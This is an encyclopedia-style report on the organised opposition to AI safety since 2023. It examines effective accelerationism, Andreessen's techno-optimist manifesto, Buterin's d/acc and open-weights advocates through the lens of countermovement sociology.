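# The organised opposition to AI safety since 2023: accelerationists, open-weights advocates and venture investors

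## What was there to oppose in 2023, and what is a countermovement?

The organised opposition to AI safety is a loose alliance of three groups that formed in 2023 to oppose the claim that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous enough to need binding rules. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that society should speed up technological progress, above all in AI. Advocates of open weights want developers to be free to publish their models for anyone to download. Venture investors and the young companies they fund brought money, lobbyists and objections to the cost of regulation. All three groups oppose the AI safety movement, which in this report means the researchers, funders, campaigners and officials who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing one takes both research and law.

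Between 2023 and December 2026, the alliance fought over the European Union's AI Act, bills in California and other states, US federal policy and seats in Congress. Its critics see an industry protecting its profits, while its members tend to describe a revolt of small firms and independent programmers against a few large laboratories and the officials who listen to them. Sociologists have studied similar conflicts for decades, both within industries and over abortion, guns and the climate, and their concepts make these descriptions easier to test.

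### What the safety movement had gained by the end of 2023

The AI safety movement developed from the early 2000s around online forums, a few research groups and a handful of large donors. It had little political influence for most of that time, but became influential within about eight months in 2023.

It began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published on 22 March. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but exempted AI development in general from the pause. Its longer list of other demands drew less attention but mattered more to what followed: new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking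 of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. No leading laboratory paused, although the letter gathered more than 30,000 signers, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

A much shorter text followed on 30 May. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, announced a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did the heads of the three laboratories then leading the field: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center pointed out that the leaders of Meta, the largest company giving its models away, had not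 signed. But the signatories of the center's *Statement on AI Risk* include at least one leader from the open side, Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a company known for releasing its image models to the public.

Licensing had meanwhile become a respectable idea in the US Senate. Altman told a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its standards. In September the subcommittee's two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a legislative framework centred on a licensing body. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice called for licensing in a joint letter that October.

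Governments then acted. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test such models.

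These measures had little legal force yet. The reporting duty in Biden's order bound companies, but the declaration, the Senate framework and the one-sentence statement bound nobody. Concern about extinction had, however, gained political standing. In January a politician who spoke of human extinction by AI would have sounded eccentric, but by November two dozen governments had signed a warning close to that.

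Not everyone who objected to the pause letter belonged to the opposition this report covers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe a sharp reaction from researchers in AI ethics, who study discrimination, the treatment of workers and other harms that AI systems already cause. These researchers thought the letter paid too much attention to speculative dangers and excused the industry for present ones. But many of them wanted more regulation, and Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and safety camps support many of the same policies. The safety movement's dispute with accelerationists and investors is over whether to have binding rules for advanced AI at all, or at least the kind of rules the movement proposed. Bristow and colleagues also warn that it is misleading to divide AI opinion into two camps, since people disagree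 on many questions at once, including whether openly released models pose a serious risk.

### Open weights and closed access

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Under closed access, the developer keeps the model's trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers. Customers send in questions and receive answers, as with GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes them for anyone to download. It need not publish the training data or code, so the older software term "open source" fits many of these releases only loosely. People who download the weights can run them privately,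 study them, adapt them to new purposes and keep using them if the developer goes out of business. They can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Two events in 2023 made this technical distinction political. In early March somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. In June Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand an explanation. In July Meta in effect replied by releasing the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research.

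Licensing is difficult to apply to open weights because a regulator that sets conditions on a licence, and may revoke it, needs a licensee who still controls the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control on release. A rule that a closed laboratory could meet with paperwork and monitoring might therefore, depending on its wording, make open release impossible. Biden's order asked the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights, but it did not impose such a rule. Still, a company whose plans depended on open release had reason to see the study as the first step towards a restriction.

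### Fields, and how conflict starts in them

In 2011 the sociologists Fligstein and McAdam, in *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, proposed a common vocabulary for studying companies, social movements and governments. Their basic unit is the strategic action field, an arena in which actors who know of one another compete under shared understandings of what is at stake, who holds power and why, and what the rules are. Fields can contain other fields. An industry is a field, and so is a single firm whose divisions compete for its budget. The losers in a field may think its rewards are unfairly divided and still agree with the winners about how the field works.

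An incumbent is an actor with disproportionate influence in a field, whose rules tend to reflect the incumbent's interests. A challenger has little influence but can usually describe a different way of ordering the field. Most challengers usually accept what the system gives them and wait for an opening rather than rebel. Many fields also contain governance units, which oversee compliance with the rules. Examples include trade associations in industry, accrediting agencies in higher education and internal affairs divisions in police departments. These units belong to the field rather than the state, and Fligstein and McAdam expect them to favour incumbents whatever their official purpose. The nearest equivalent to a governance unit in AI was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to share safety practices for frontier models, those among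 the most capable of their time.

A field's settlement is the set of rules and norms it arrives at after open conflict. Fligstein and McAdam think it is rare for everyone to take institutions for granted, which is how earlier theorists tended to explain their stability. They treat settlement as a matter of degree, ranging from everything being open to dispute to nothing being open to dispute, and a field can drift back and forth along that range for decades.

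The politics of AI in 2023 were still largely unsettled. Fligstein and McAdam call this an emerging field, in which two or more actors already have to take account of each other but have not agreed on the basic conditions. Their example is the American car industry between 1890 and 1920. In an emerging field, it is unclear who will become an incumbent and who a challenger, and money matters less than usual, so a coalition of relatively poor groups with skilful organisers can beat richer ones. This fairly describes how a few non-profits came to set the agenda for a summit of governments, though they also had the signatures of three laboratory heads, a resource that most poor coalitions lack.

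On this theory, open conflict begins through three mechanisms. One is that someone interprets a change as a serious threat to the group or an opportunity for it. The signatories of the pause letter did this in March 2023. Much of the press treated GPT-4 as an impressive new product, but the signatories saw an "out-of-control race" that they said endangered everyone.

An alarm of this sort fades unless an organisation with staff, contacts and money takes it up, a step Fligstein and McAdam call organisational appropriation. The Center for AI Safety took this step in May. It took a worry that had circulated for years in forums and technical papers and reduced it to one sentence that people who agreed on little else could sign. It confirmed the signatures by email or in person and presented the signed statement to the world's press.

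Then somebody has to break the usual rules of conduct. Companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell and resist being licensed to sell it. Altman departed from both habits in one hearing when he asked senators to license the most advanced work in an industry where OpenAI was a leader. Once one member of a field acts like this, Fligstein and McAdam expect others to respond in kind. The result would be an episode of contention, in which more than one side mobilises for a sustained period and participants share a sense that nobody knows the rules any longer.

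A scheme this general is easy to fit to events after they have happened, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. The scheme is more useful when applied to the other side. Actors interpret each other's moves from their own positions, so someone building a company on downloadable models could see a danger in what a safety campaigner called a response to danger. The opposition went through the same three mechanisms a few months later, with regulation replacing GPT-4 as the perceived danger.

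Regulation can also create a field where none existed. Fligstein and McAdam illustrate this with a hypothetical bill in Congress. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges and universities in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each competes with the small set of institutions it regards as its peers. If Congress took up a sweeping reform that threatened the tax status of them all, they would belong to a single field for as long as the fight lasted. Their old divisions would matter much less, and large and small institutions would probably unite against the bill.

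This partly explains an otherwise odd alliance. A programmer who adapts free models at home, a start-up with ten employees, a venture fund with billions of dollars and a company the size of Meta usually have few interests in common, but a licensing law could give them a shared interest in opposing it.

But the analogy is imperfect. A change in tax status would affect every university, whereas the reporting duty in Biden's order applied only to models trained at a cost no small firm could afford, and the pause letter concerned only systems beyond GPT-4. The heads of the leading laboratories had also asked for regulation, while university presidents would be unlikely to recommend the tax. For the alliance to form, someone had to persuade many people whom the 2023 proposals did not directly affect that later rules would reach them. Some of those people may have been right to believe it.

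### When countermovements arise

In the simplest sense, a countermovement is an organised effort to oppose the aims of an existing social movement. In her chapter for Derichs and Fennert (2014), *Women's Movements and Countermovements*, the sociologist Simin Fadaee reports that some earlier writers defined countermovements as resisting social change as such, while others required only that they mobilise against another movement. Accelerationists want more change, sooner, so they could not be a countermovement under the first definition. Fadaee adopts the second, which lets a countermovement be for or against change.

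Investors and large companies can be part of a countermovement under the definition in the standard article on the subject, by David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg (1996). They define countermovements as networks of individuals and organisations that share many of the original movement's concerns and make rival claims on the state. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) applies that definition to the American opposition to climate policy, a loosely coordinated group of corporations, trade associations, think tanks, foundations and public relations firms. Some members were protecting a market, while others sincerely believed that government control of the economy was the greater evil. The opposition to AI safety is likely to contain a similar mixture. This comparison is about organisation and doesn't settle who is right, since opponents of climate policy disputed warming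 that scientists had measured, while the AI dispute in 2023 was largely over a forecast.

According to Fadaee's summary of Meyer and Staggenborg, countermovements arise when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some part of the population, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise.

By November 2023 the AI safety movement had many signs of success. Little of that success was yet in law, but Fadaee counts favourable press coverage and a place on the legislative agenda as enough to put opponents on alert. A victory can even help the losing side more than the winners. The main example in Staggenborg (2024), *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, is *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that legalised abortion across the United States and shifted momentum to abortion's opponents. By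 1992 both movements had learned that a defeat could help them, so when the Court upheld *Roe* but allowed new restrictions, each quickly claimed to have lost.

Some researchers would attribute countermovements to government action rather than to campaigners' progress. According to *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of organisations that opposed climate policy around the world between 1990 and 2018, state action is especially likely to provoke opposition because laws impose costs, reach people who never listen to activists and offer a single target to attack. If the same holds for AI, the executive order should have provoked more opposition than the pause letter did.

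The timing is a problem for both versions. Effective accelerationism began in 2022, before the letter, the order or the summit, and programmers had been arguing for open software for decades, so the safety movement's success cannot have created either. More plausibly, that success gave existing groups an enemy, an audience and a reason to work together. The climate case looks similar. *Foundations of climate change denial* dates the countermovement from the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, but Brulle and Aronczyk find a think tank casting doubt on climate science in 1989, and trace part of the opposition to western ranchers and miners who rebelled against federal land rules around 1980.

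Threatened interests are also easy to find, if one counts threats that people foresaw. Publishers of open weights stood to lose most from licensing and liability, for the reasons given above. Start-ups feared compliance costs, and their investors feared that the start-ups would lose value. Almost none of these harms had occurred by the end of 2023. But Meyer and Staggenborg's condition concerns a movement's goals, and on that reading 2023 satisfies it, because the safety movement had said openly that it wanted regulators, audits and liability. How much these measures would have burdened small companies is a separate, disputed question.

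Political allies were the scarcest of the three. For most of the year the White House, the British government and senators of both parties were competing to look serious about AI risk. The opposition's openings came in November, when France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and in December, when Donald Trump, campaigning to return to the presidency, promised to cancel Biden's order. By then e/acc and sympathetic investors had been making their case in public for months. A countermovement with money and connections can recruit allies rather than wait for them to appear, which the theory seems to underplay a little.

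Such advantages affect how long an opposition lasts as well as whether it starts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grow during policy fights and after events that draw public attention, but that the side with steadier income keeps growing longer. The gun rights groups had steadier income and depended far less on the news. In 2023 the AI safety movement had donors and a run of headlines, while its opponents included people who managed very large sums of money professionally.

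Meyer and Staggenborg, quoted by Fadaee, observe that opposition is more likely to become a lasting countermovement if it can present the dispute as part of a larger division over values. A disagreement about reporting thresholds and licence conditions will not keep many people angry for long. Opponents had to turn it into an argument about progress, freedom and the future of civilisation, which effective accelerationists had been making since 2022.

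## What do effective accelerationists believe, and how did investors come to adopt their language?

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, during the Covid pandemic. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, winter 2024) gives a sympathetic history of the movement. Many regulars in the conversations were engineers at large technology companies who found their employers timid and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. In May 2022 one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in a tweet that he later admitted was half a joke. The name made fun of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of AI safety's donors and researchers had come from effective altruism.

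The founders gave their own account in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an unofficial transcript of an audio conversation held in early March 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter. According to "bayeslord", another pseudonymous founder, at first five to twenty people would turn up at three or four in the morning. Partly by accident, the group published short principles instead of long essays, and bayeslord thought this had helped the idea spread because it gave critics so little to argue against. This brevity also makes the doctrine hard to test. The founders did set it out in order once, on 10 July 2022, when Beff Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that they offered as a "physics-first view" of the movement.

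In December 2023, Forbes identified Jezos, against his will, as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google (Baker-White, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?*, 2023). Verdon had also co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models and that had raised about $14 million, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The movement's main theorist therefore had a financial interest in faster AI from the movement's first year, though he seems to have held his views before he had the company.

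### From thermodynamics to "the will of the universe"

The argument starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed in the 2010s that matter under a steady supply of outside energy, such as molecules in sunlight, may tend to settle into arrangements that absorb and give off that energy well. He called this dissipative adaptation and thought it might help to explain how life began. Behind it stands a result that Gavin Crooks proved for very small systems:

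P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy (roughly, the disorder) that a change produces, and k is a constant. A change that produces a lot of entropy is exponentially more likely than its reverse, which is why eggs do not unscramble.

Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy available to do work, and turns it into more entropy. Crooks's formula does not support a claim this strong, because it relates a change to its reversal and does not rank two different changes. England extended the formula to compare different outcomes, but his version also includes other factors, such as how easily the system can reach each outcome, so the outcome that dissipates the most energy may still be improbable. The founders also cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that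 combines three separate results.

The founders then treat evolution as a special case of the principle and intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. In their account, capitalism directs resources to the useful ones and is "hence a form of intelligence". Each step relies on a resemblance that the founders treat as a derivation. England's mathematics concerns heat and work in physical systems, and a company can prosper by using less energy than its rivals.

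The next claim is that nature already tends towards greater energy use. Verdon likes to measure this growth on the Kardashev scale, a Soviet astronomer's ranking of civilisations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The founders begin by saying that matter turns free energy into entropy, but by the time they reach the "will of the universe", they say that civilisations turn it into "utility". The Sun produces entropy far faster than any civilisation, so preferring a civilisation to a star requires a reason from outside thermodynamics. The founders introduce such a reason with the word "utility", but they don't argue for it.

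Jezos and bayeslord move from description to recommendation in a single sentence, where they write that e/acc aims not only to acknowledge the adaptive principle but to "help its acceleration". Nothing before that sentence is about what anyone should do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be without some added value. A reader made the same point below the founders' post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

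The belief that progress is inevitable creates another problem for e/acc. Mother Jones described its fans as believing that speeding up profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable. If it is inevitable, a six-month pause is futile and hardly worth opposing. Verdon faced this difficulty in a 2026 interview on Manifold, physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He said that nobody has the power to stop progress, but that people can avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there". That is a sensible answer, but earlier in the conversation he had dismissed suffering as not objective from the standpoint of physics, and progress isn't objective by that standard either.

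Accelerationists have two better arguments than this. The first, which Verdon now relies on, starts from the widely shared wish for our civilisation to last. It holds that systems fail if they stop adapting when their environment changes, so a civilisation must keep growing in knowledge and power to survive. This argument is valid in form and does not require a cosmic will, but it depends on the factual claim that faster AI development makes civilisation more likely to last, which the safety movement denies. The second argument, made by a participant called anton in the 2023 audio room, is that nearly everyone lived in misery for most of history and technology ended it. I think this is the movement's best argument, and it does not depend on physics. Its weakness is that it relies on the record of past technologies, none of which killed everyone when they failed.

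Effective accelerationists do not promise that human beings in particular will survive. The founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and expect intelligence to move into machines in order to reach the stars. They say nobody need fear that these successors will be unconscious, because conscious machines will have an evolutionary advantage, but they give no evidence for this. In 2026 Verdon listed several futures: humans who stay as they are and gradually die out, humans who change their genes, humans who merge with machines, and machines with no human connection. He expects all of them to happen and said he was at peace with that. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, from May 2025, criticises the movement on these grounds, saying it subordinates human dignity to a supposedly inevitable technology.

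### Markets, variety and the fear of control

The political half of the doctrine is easier to defend. The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, hold that societies are too complex for any central authority to model, that officials see only part of what is going on, and that errors at the top spread to everyone below. Competing firms, in their view, try many things at once and keep what works. They argue that suppressing variety slows improvement, and support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness.

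Fisher's theorem concerns inherited variation and the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes. By fitness he meant success at leaving descendants, which need not be good for anyone else. More importantly, selection works by letting failures die. A society can tolerate this when a start-up fails, but it cannot learn from an error that destroys it. Verdon conceded in 2023 that more variance means "more potential for downside" and weighed the upside against it, which is reasonable only if people can recover from the worst outcome.

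His own example does not quite fit either. He contrasted China's single Covid policy with the United States, where each state set its own and the country could compare results. But the states were making rules, so the example supports experimenting with regulation at least as well as having none. A movement that took it seriously might have welcomed different AI laws in different states.

The movement's trust in markets stems from a fear of what safety rules would require. In the same audio room, bayeslord traced this fear to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", and summarised Bostrom as recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. The summary is loose, since Bostrom was asking what it would take to survive if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, but his answer did include far stronger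 policing and global governance. Such a system seemed more plausible to bayeslord when Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who funded effective altruism until his exchange collapsed in 2022, began spending on politics. The founders worried most about computer chips, because so few firms make them that a regulator could control AI by regulating those firms.

bayeslord also had a more original point. If a few powerful systems sit behind company servers while everyone else has weak tools, anyone who gets hold of a powerful one for criminal purposes has a large advantage. Spread the capability widely, and banks, hospitals and the rest can adapt as it arrives. Verdon still regards a large gap in AI capability between companies or countries as the greatest danger, and told Reason in 2024 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad human range of abilities, must stay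 beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

The fear of concentrated power does not depend on e/acc's thermodynamic arguments, and many people who reject the rest of e/acc share it. But markets can concentrate power too. bayeslord admitted in 2023 that if models kept improving with size, the next few years would bring more centralisation, with no regulator involved. By 2026 Verdon was accusing Anthropic of being close to a single dominant AI, and said the market did not want one. Yet Anthropic is a private company that reached its position with investors' money and paying customers. Verdon is also relaxed about some kinds of concentration. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that billionaires are "kind of proof-of-stake voting" (Fortune, 2023), a reference to a cryptocurrency system in which influence depends on how much one owns.

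### "Doomers" and "decels"

In e/acc usage, a "doomer" expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, wants to slow technology down. Variants such as "doomercel" and "safetycel" are insults that echo "incel", the word for resentful men without partners.

Verdon meant the contempt to help counter despair about AI. He said in 2023 that he had seen talented friends grow depressed from reading about AI catastrophe and had heard of suicides, so he set out to engineer a "viral ideology of positivity" in which people who build things were the heroes. But the language also has political effects. The term "decel" groups the pause letter's signatories with opponents of economic growth, although the letter did not call for a halt to most AI development. It also presents a disagreement about evidence as a difference of temperament. Asked in 2026 what he says to people who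 fear that AI will kill everyone, Verdon joked that he asks whether they have an anxiety disorder.

After the joke, he argued that people steer towards whatever they imagine, so worrying about catastrophe makes it more likely. His example was virologists who study dangerous viruses and let one escape. Research on a danger can create it, but it does not follow that ignoring a danger makes it go away.

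The founders of e/acc are sometimes more moderate than their vocabulary suggests. Asparouhova quotes a message in which bayeslord, one of the founders, asked followers to stop claiming that e/acc opposes work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The message called "reliability engineering" valuable, but in it bayeslord also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

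### How Marc Andreessen came to the movement

The "pmarca" in the 2023 transcript is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He brought his own views to the discussion, telling the room that society's main trouble since the 1970s had been too little change and that slow growth had turned politics into a fight over a fixed pie. He described himself as an "un-ironic accelerationist", and when he asked whether that made him an effective one, Verdon answered, "Nailed it."

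This exchange came before the pause letter, the extinction statement and Biden's executive order, so Andreessen cannot have taken up the language in reply to them. He was already thinking about regulation, though. He compared AI safety writers to Lenin, a crank whom nobody read for decades until the German government put him on a train to Russia with money behind him. The moral was to beware of "scribblers" and of governments that back them. One could try to build the technology before the rules arrived, he said, or settle in for a long war. (The story also fits a handful of pseudonymous writers who found a billionaire.)

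Others followed in 2023. Garry Tan, the president of the start-up school Y Combinator, aligned himself with e/acc, and Baker-White counted "several dozen other Silicon Valley luminaries" who did the same. Some just added the tag to their names online. The investor Joe Lonsdale introduced an interview with Verdon by presenting e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements".

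It is easy to see why e/acc appealed to venture investors, whose job is to put money into whatever looks useful. Verdon had described a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Land, that drives civilisation forward by assigning money to whatever is useful. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White calls both e/acc and effective altruism a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's usual impulses. This is partly right about Andreessen. He had complained of stagnation for years, so e/acc did not convert him, but he did not invent his beliefs to avoid a licensing law either. The founders of e/acc gave him a name for those beliefs, an audience of engineers and a set of enemies.

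### The manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, became the movement's most widely read text. In place of footnotes, it ends with a list of "patron saints" to read. The first two are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, and the list also includes Adam Smith.

Much of the content also comes from the effective accelerationists. Andreessen believes in "embracing variance", regards the market as an evolving intelligence, and defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants everyone to use as much energy as Americans do, and then a thousand times more. But he leaves out the physics and the idea that machines will succeed humans, which leaves a doctrine that an investor can present to a senator. He doesn't list the physicist Jeremy England among his patron saints or claim that the universe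 has a will, and he insists that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is.

Andreessen argues from economics rather than thermodynamics. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value their inventions create, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. The estimate is an average over past American innovation, so it is weak evidence about a new technology whose possible harms are in dispute. Andreessen also adds an appeal to national strength, since he wants America and its allies to lead, and a moral charge absent from the founders' *Notes*. He writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He does not count the deaths that moving too fast could cause.

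Andreessen begins his section on enemies by saying that they are bad ideas, not bad people. He then describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" under names that include existential risk, sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. The list groups AI safety researchers with AI ethicists, though the two had quarrelled over the pause letter in spring 2023, and with corporate environmental reporting. Andreessen also names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture as enemies, which let him present a large venture firm as an insurgent. Elsewhere he accused safety advocates of serving the big AI companies.

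Andreessen denies that his manifesto is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both denials the day after it appeared, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. A text that names central planning, socialism and the precautionary principle as enemies is plainly political. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted "we believe" 113 times in the manifesto and read it as the creed of a religion of progress. He also finds it ironic that Friedrich Hayek, one of the manifesto's saints, fiercely criticised an earlier "religion of the engineers" in nineteenth-century France.

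*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three rival camps. Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationism, *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents those who fear extinction, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of present harms. The comparison covers four dimensions: the future each camp hopes for or fears, its view of the social order, the role of science, and how much choice people have.

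| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Extinction unless AI is halted or strictly controlled | Abundance through growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Who should steer | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | Affected communities |
| What is inevitable without the remedy | Catastrophe | Stagnation | Deeper inequality |

The camps disagree sharply on most dimensions, but Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that they agree on the fourth. Each camp treats the course of AI as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. The two researchers think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider, and they recommend judging rules by observed results instead.

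This is a close reading of three documents, so it cannot show how common such beliefs are in any camp. The researchers also say that they do not explain how these ideas reach policymakers. "Inevitable unless we act" is a weak kind of determinism because it applies to any warning. Andreessen also ends by quoting the physicist David Deutsch that the future is open. The finding fits Verdon much better than it fits Andreessen, whose text the researchers chose partly because accelerationism has few formal organisations. They therefore studied a version from which Andreessen, an investor, had already removed the physics and the idea of successors to humanity.

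### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a long reply under the label "d/acc". The d stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does serious harm, but he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He argued that some inventions make it easier to attack and others to protect oneself, and that societies should deliberately speed up the protective kind. His examples included air filtration, early detection of epidemics, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true online.

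Buterin shared e/acc's distrust of concentrated power and was wary of handing AI to one government or laboratory. But he disagreed with e/acc about AI itself. Like the safety movement, he considered it fundamentally different from earlier technologies because it could produce minds that outcompete ours. The historical argument for acceleration assumes that AI is similar to those technologies.

Many tools serve both attack and defence, since software that finds security holes helps whoever runs it first, and markets don't automatically pay for defence, so Buterin's proposal needs someone to steer development. He partly accepted this in January 2025, by which time d/acc was closer to the pause letter than to Verdon's position. He favoured legal liability and, if that proved too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an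 emergency.

### A movement with hardly any organisation

Nobody knows how many effective accelerationists there are. Asparouhova described the movement as still close-knit and online, and an informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis found supporters split about evenly between left and right. Some came from older circles. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says that e/acc covers everything its author used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists, which were home to a libertarian futurism that flourished in the 1990s.

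Outside social media, e/acc had a newsletter, podcast appearances and some parties, a few of which effective altruists attended. Asparouhova found no agenda and thought e/acc was better understood as a reflection of changing moods in the industry. The Alliance for the Future, a small Washington non-profit that Brian Chau directed from early 2024, did lobby for similar views, but it was always much smaller than the safety movement's institutions.

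In Fligstein and McAdam's terms, the founders had identified a threat and broken the usual rules of polite argument, but they lacked an organisation to advance their cause. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had staff, money and a media operation. In October 2023 its podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* invited listeners to join "this Techno-Optimist movement", and the firm reissued it on 1 January 2026. By then Verdon was willing to discuss compromise. He told Manifold that he had wanted e/acc to be the antithesis to a Bay Area in which every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab", and that the time had come for a synthesis.

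## Why did advocates of open weights oppose safety rules, and does the evidence support them?

Better-known figures than the founders of effective accelerationism also feared concentrated power. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order and the day before the Bletchley summit opened. It gathered 1,821 signatures. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that people abuse closed ones too, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight corporate control could protect society.

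The signatories included people who build and fund AI as well as prominent critics of the industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed, as did Arthur Mensch, who runs the French start-up Mistral, and Anjney Midha of the venture firm a16z. The critics included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The signatories said they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. They didn't try to agree on a policy, and objected only to "the wrong kind of regulation".

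### Several interests behind one slogan

Academic researchers had the clearest interest in open weights. They usually need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and they need the same unchanged model to repeat an experiment, but developers of closed models regularly retire theirs. Safety filters on closed models also hinder some research, such as simulating how abusive people behave online.

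Civil-society groups cared more about who would control the technology. Mozilla told a US Senate forum in November 2023 that the response to AI should include binding rules. Four months later Mozilla (2024) joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, in asking the White House and Congress for "great caution" over regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla could consistently want rules on how companies use AI and few rules on who may publish it, so it should not be counted as an opponent of safety rules in general. It also had some commercial interest, having founded an AI company and a venture fund.

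Small developers feared rules that assume a developer can monitor its users. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group, publishes its own models, and Hugging Face runs the website where most people download models made by others. In 2024 both joined Mozilla in criticising SB 1047, a proposed safety law in California.

Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give models away at little cost to its main business. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. Free models also make it harder for rivals to sell theirs.

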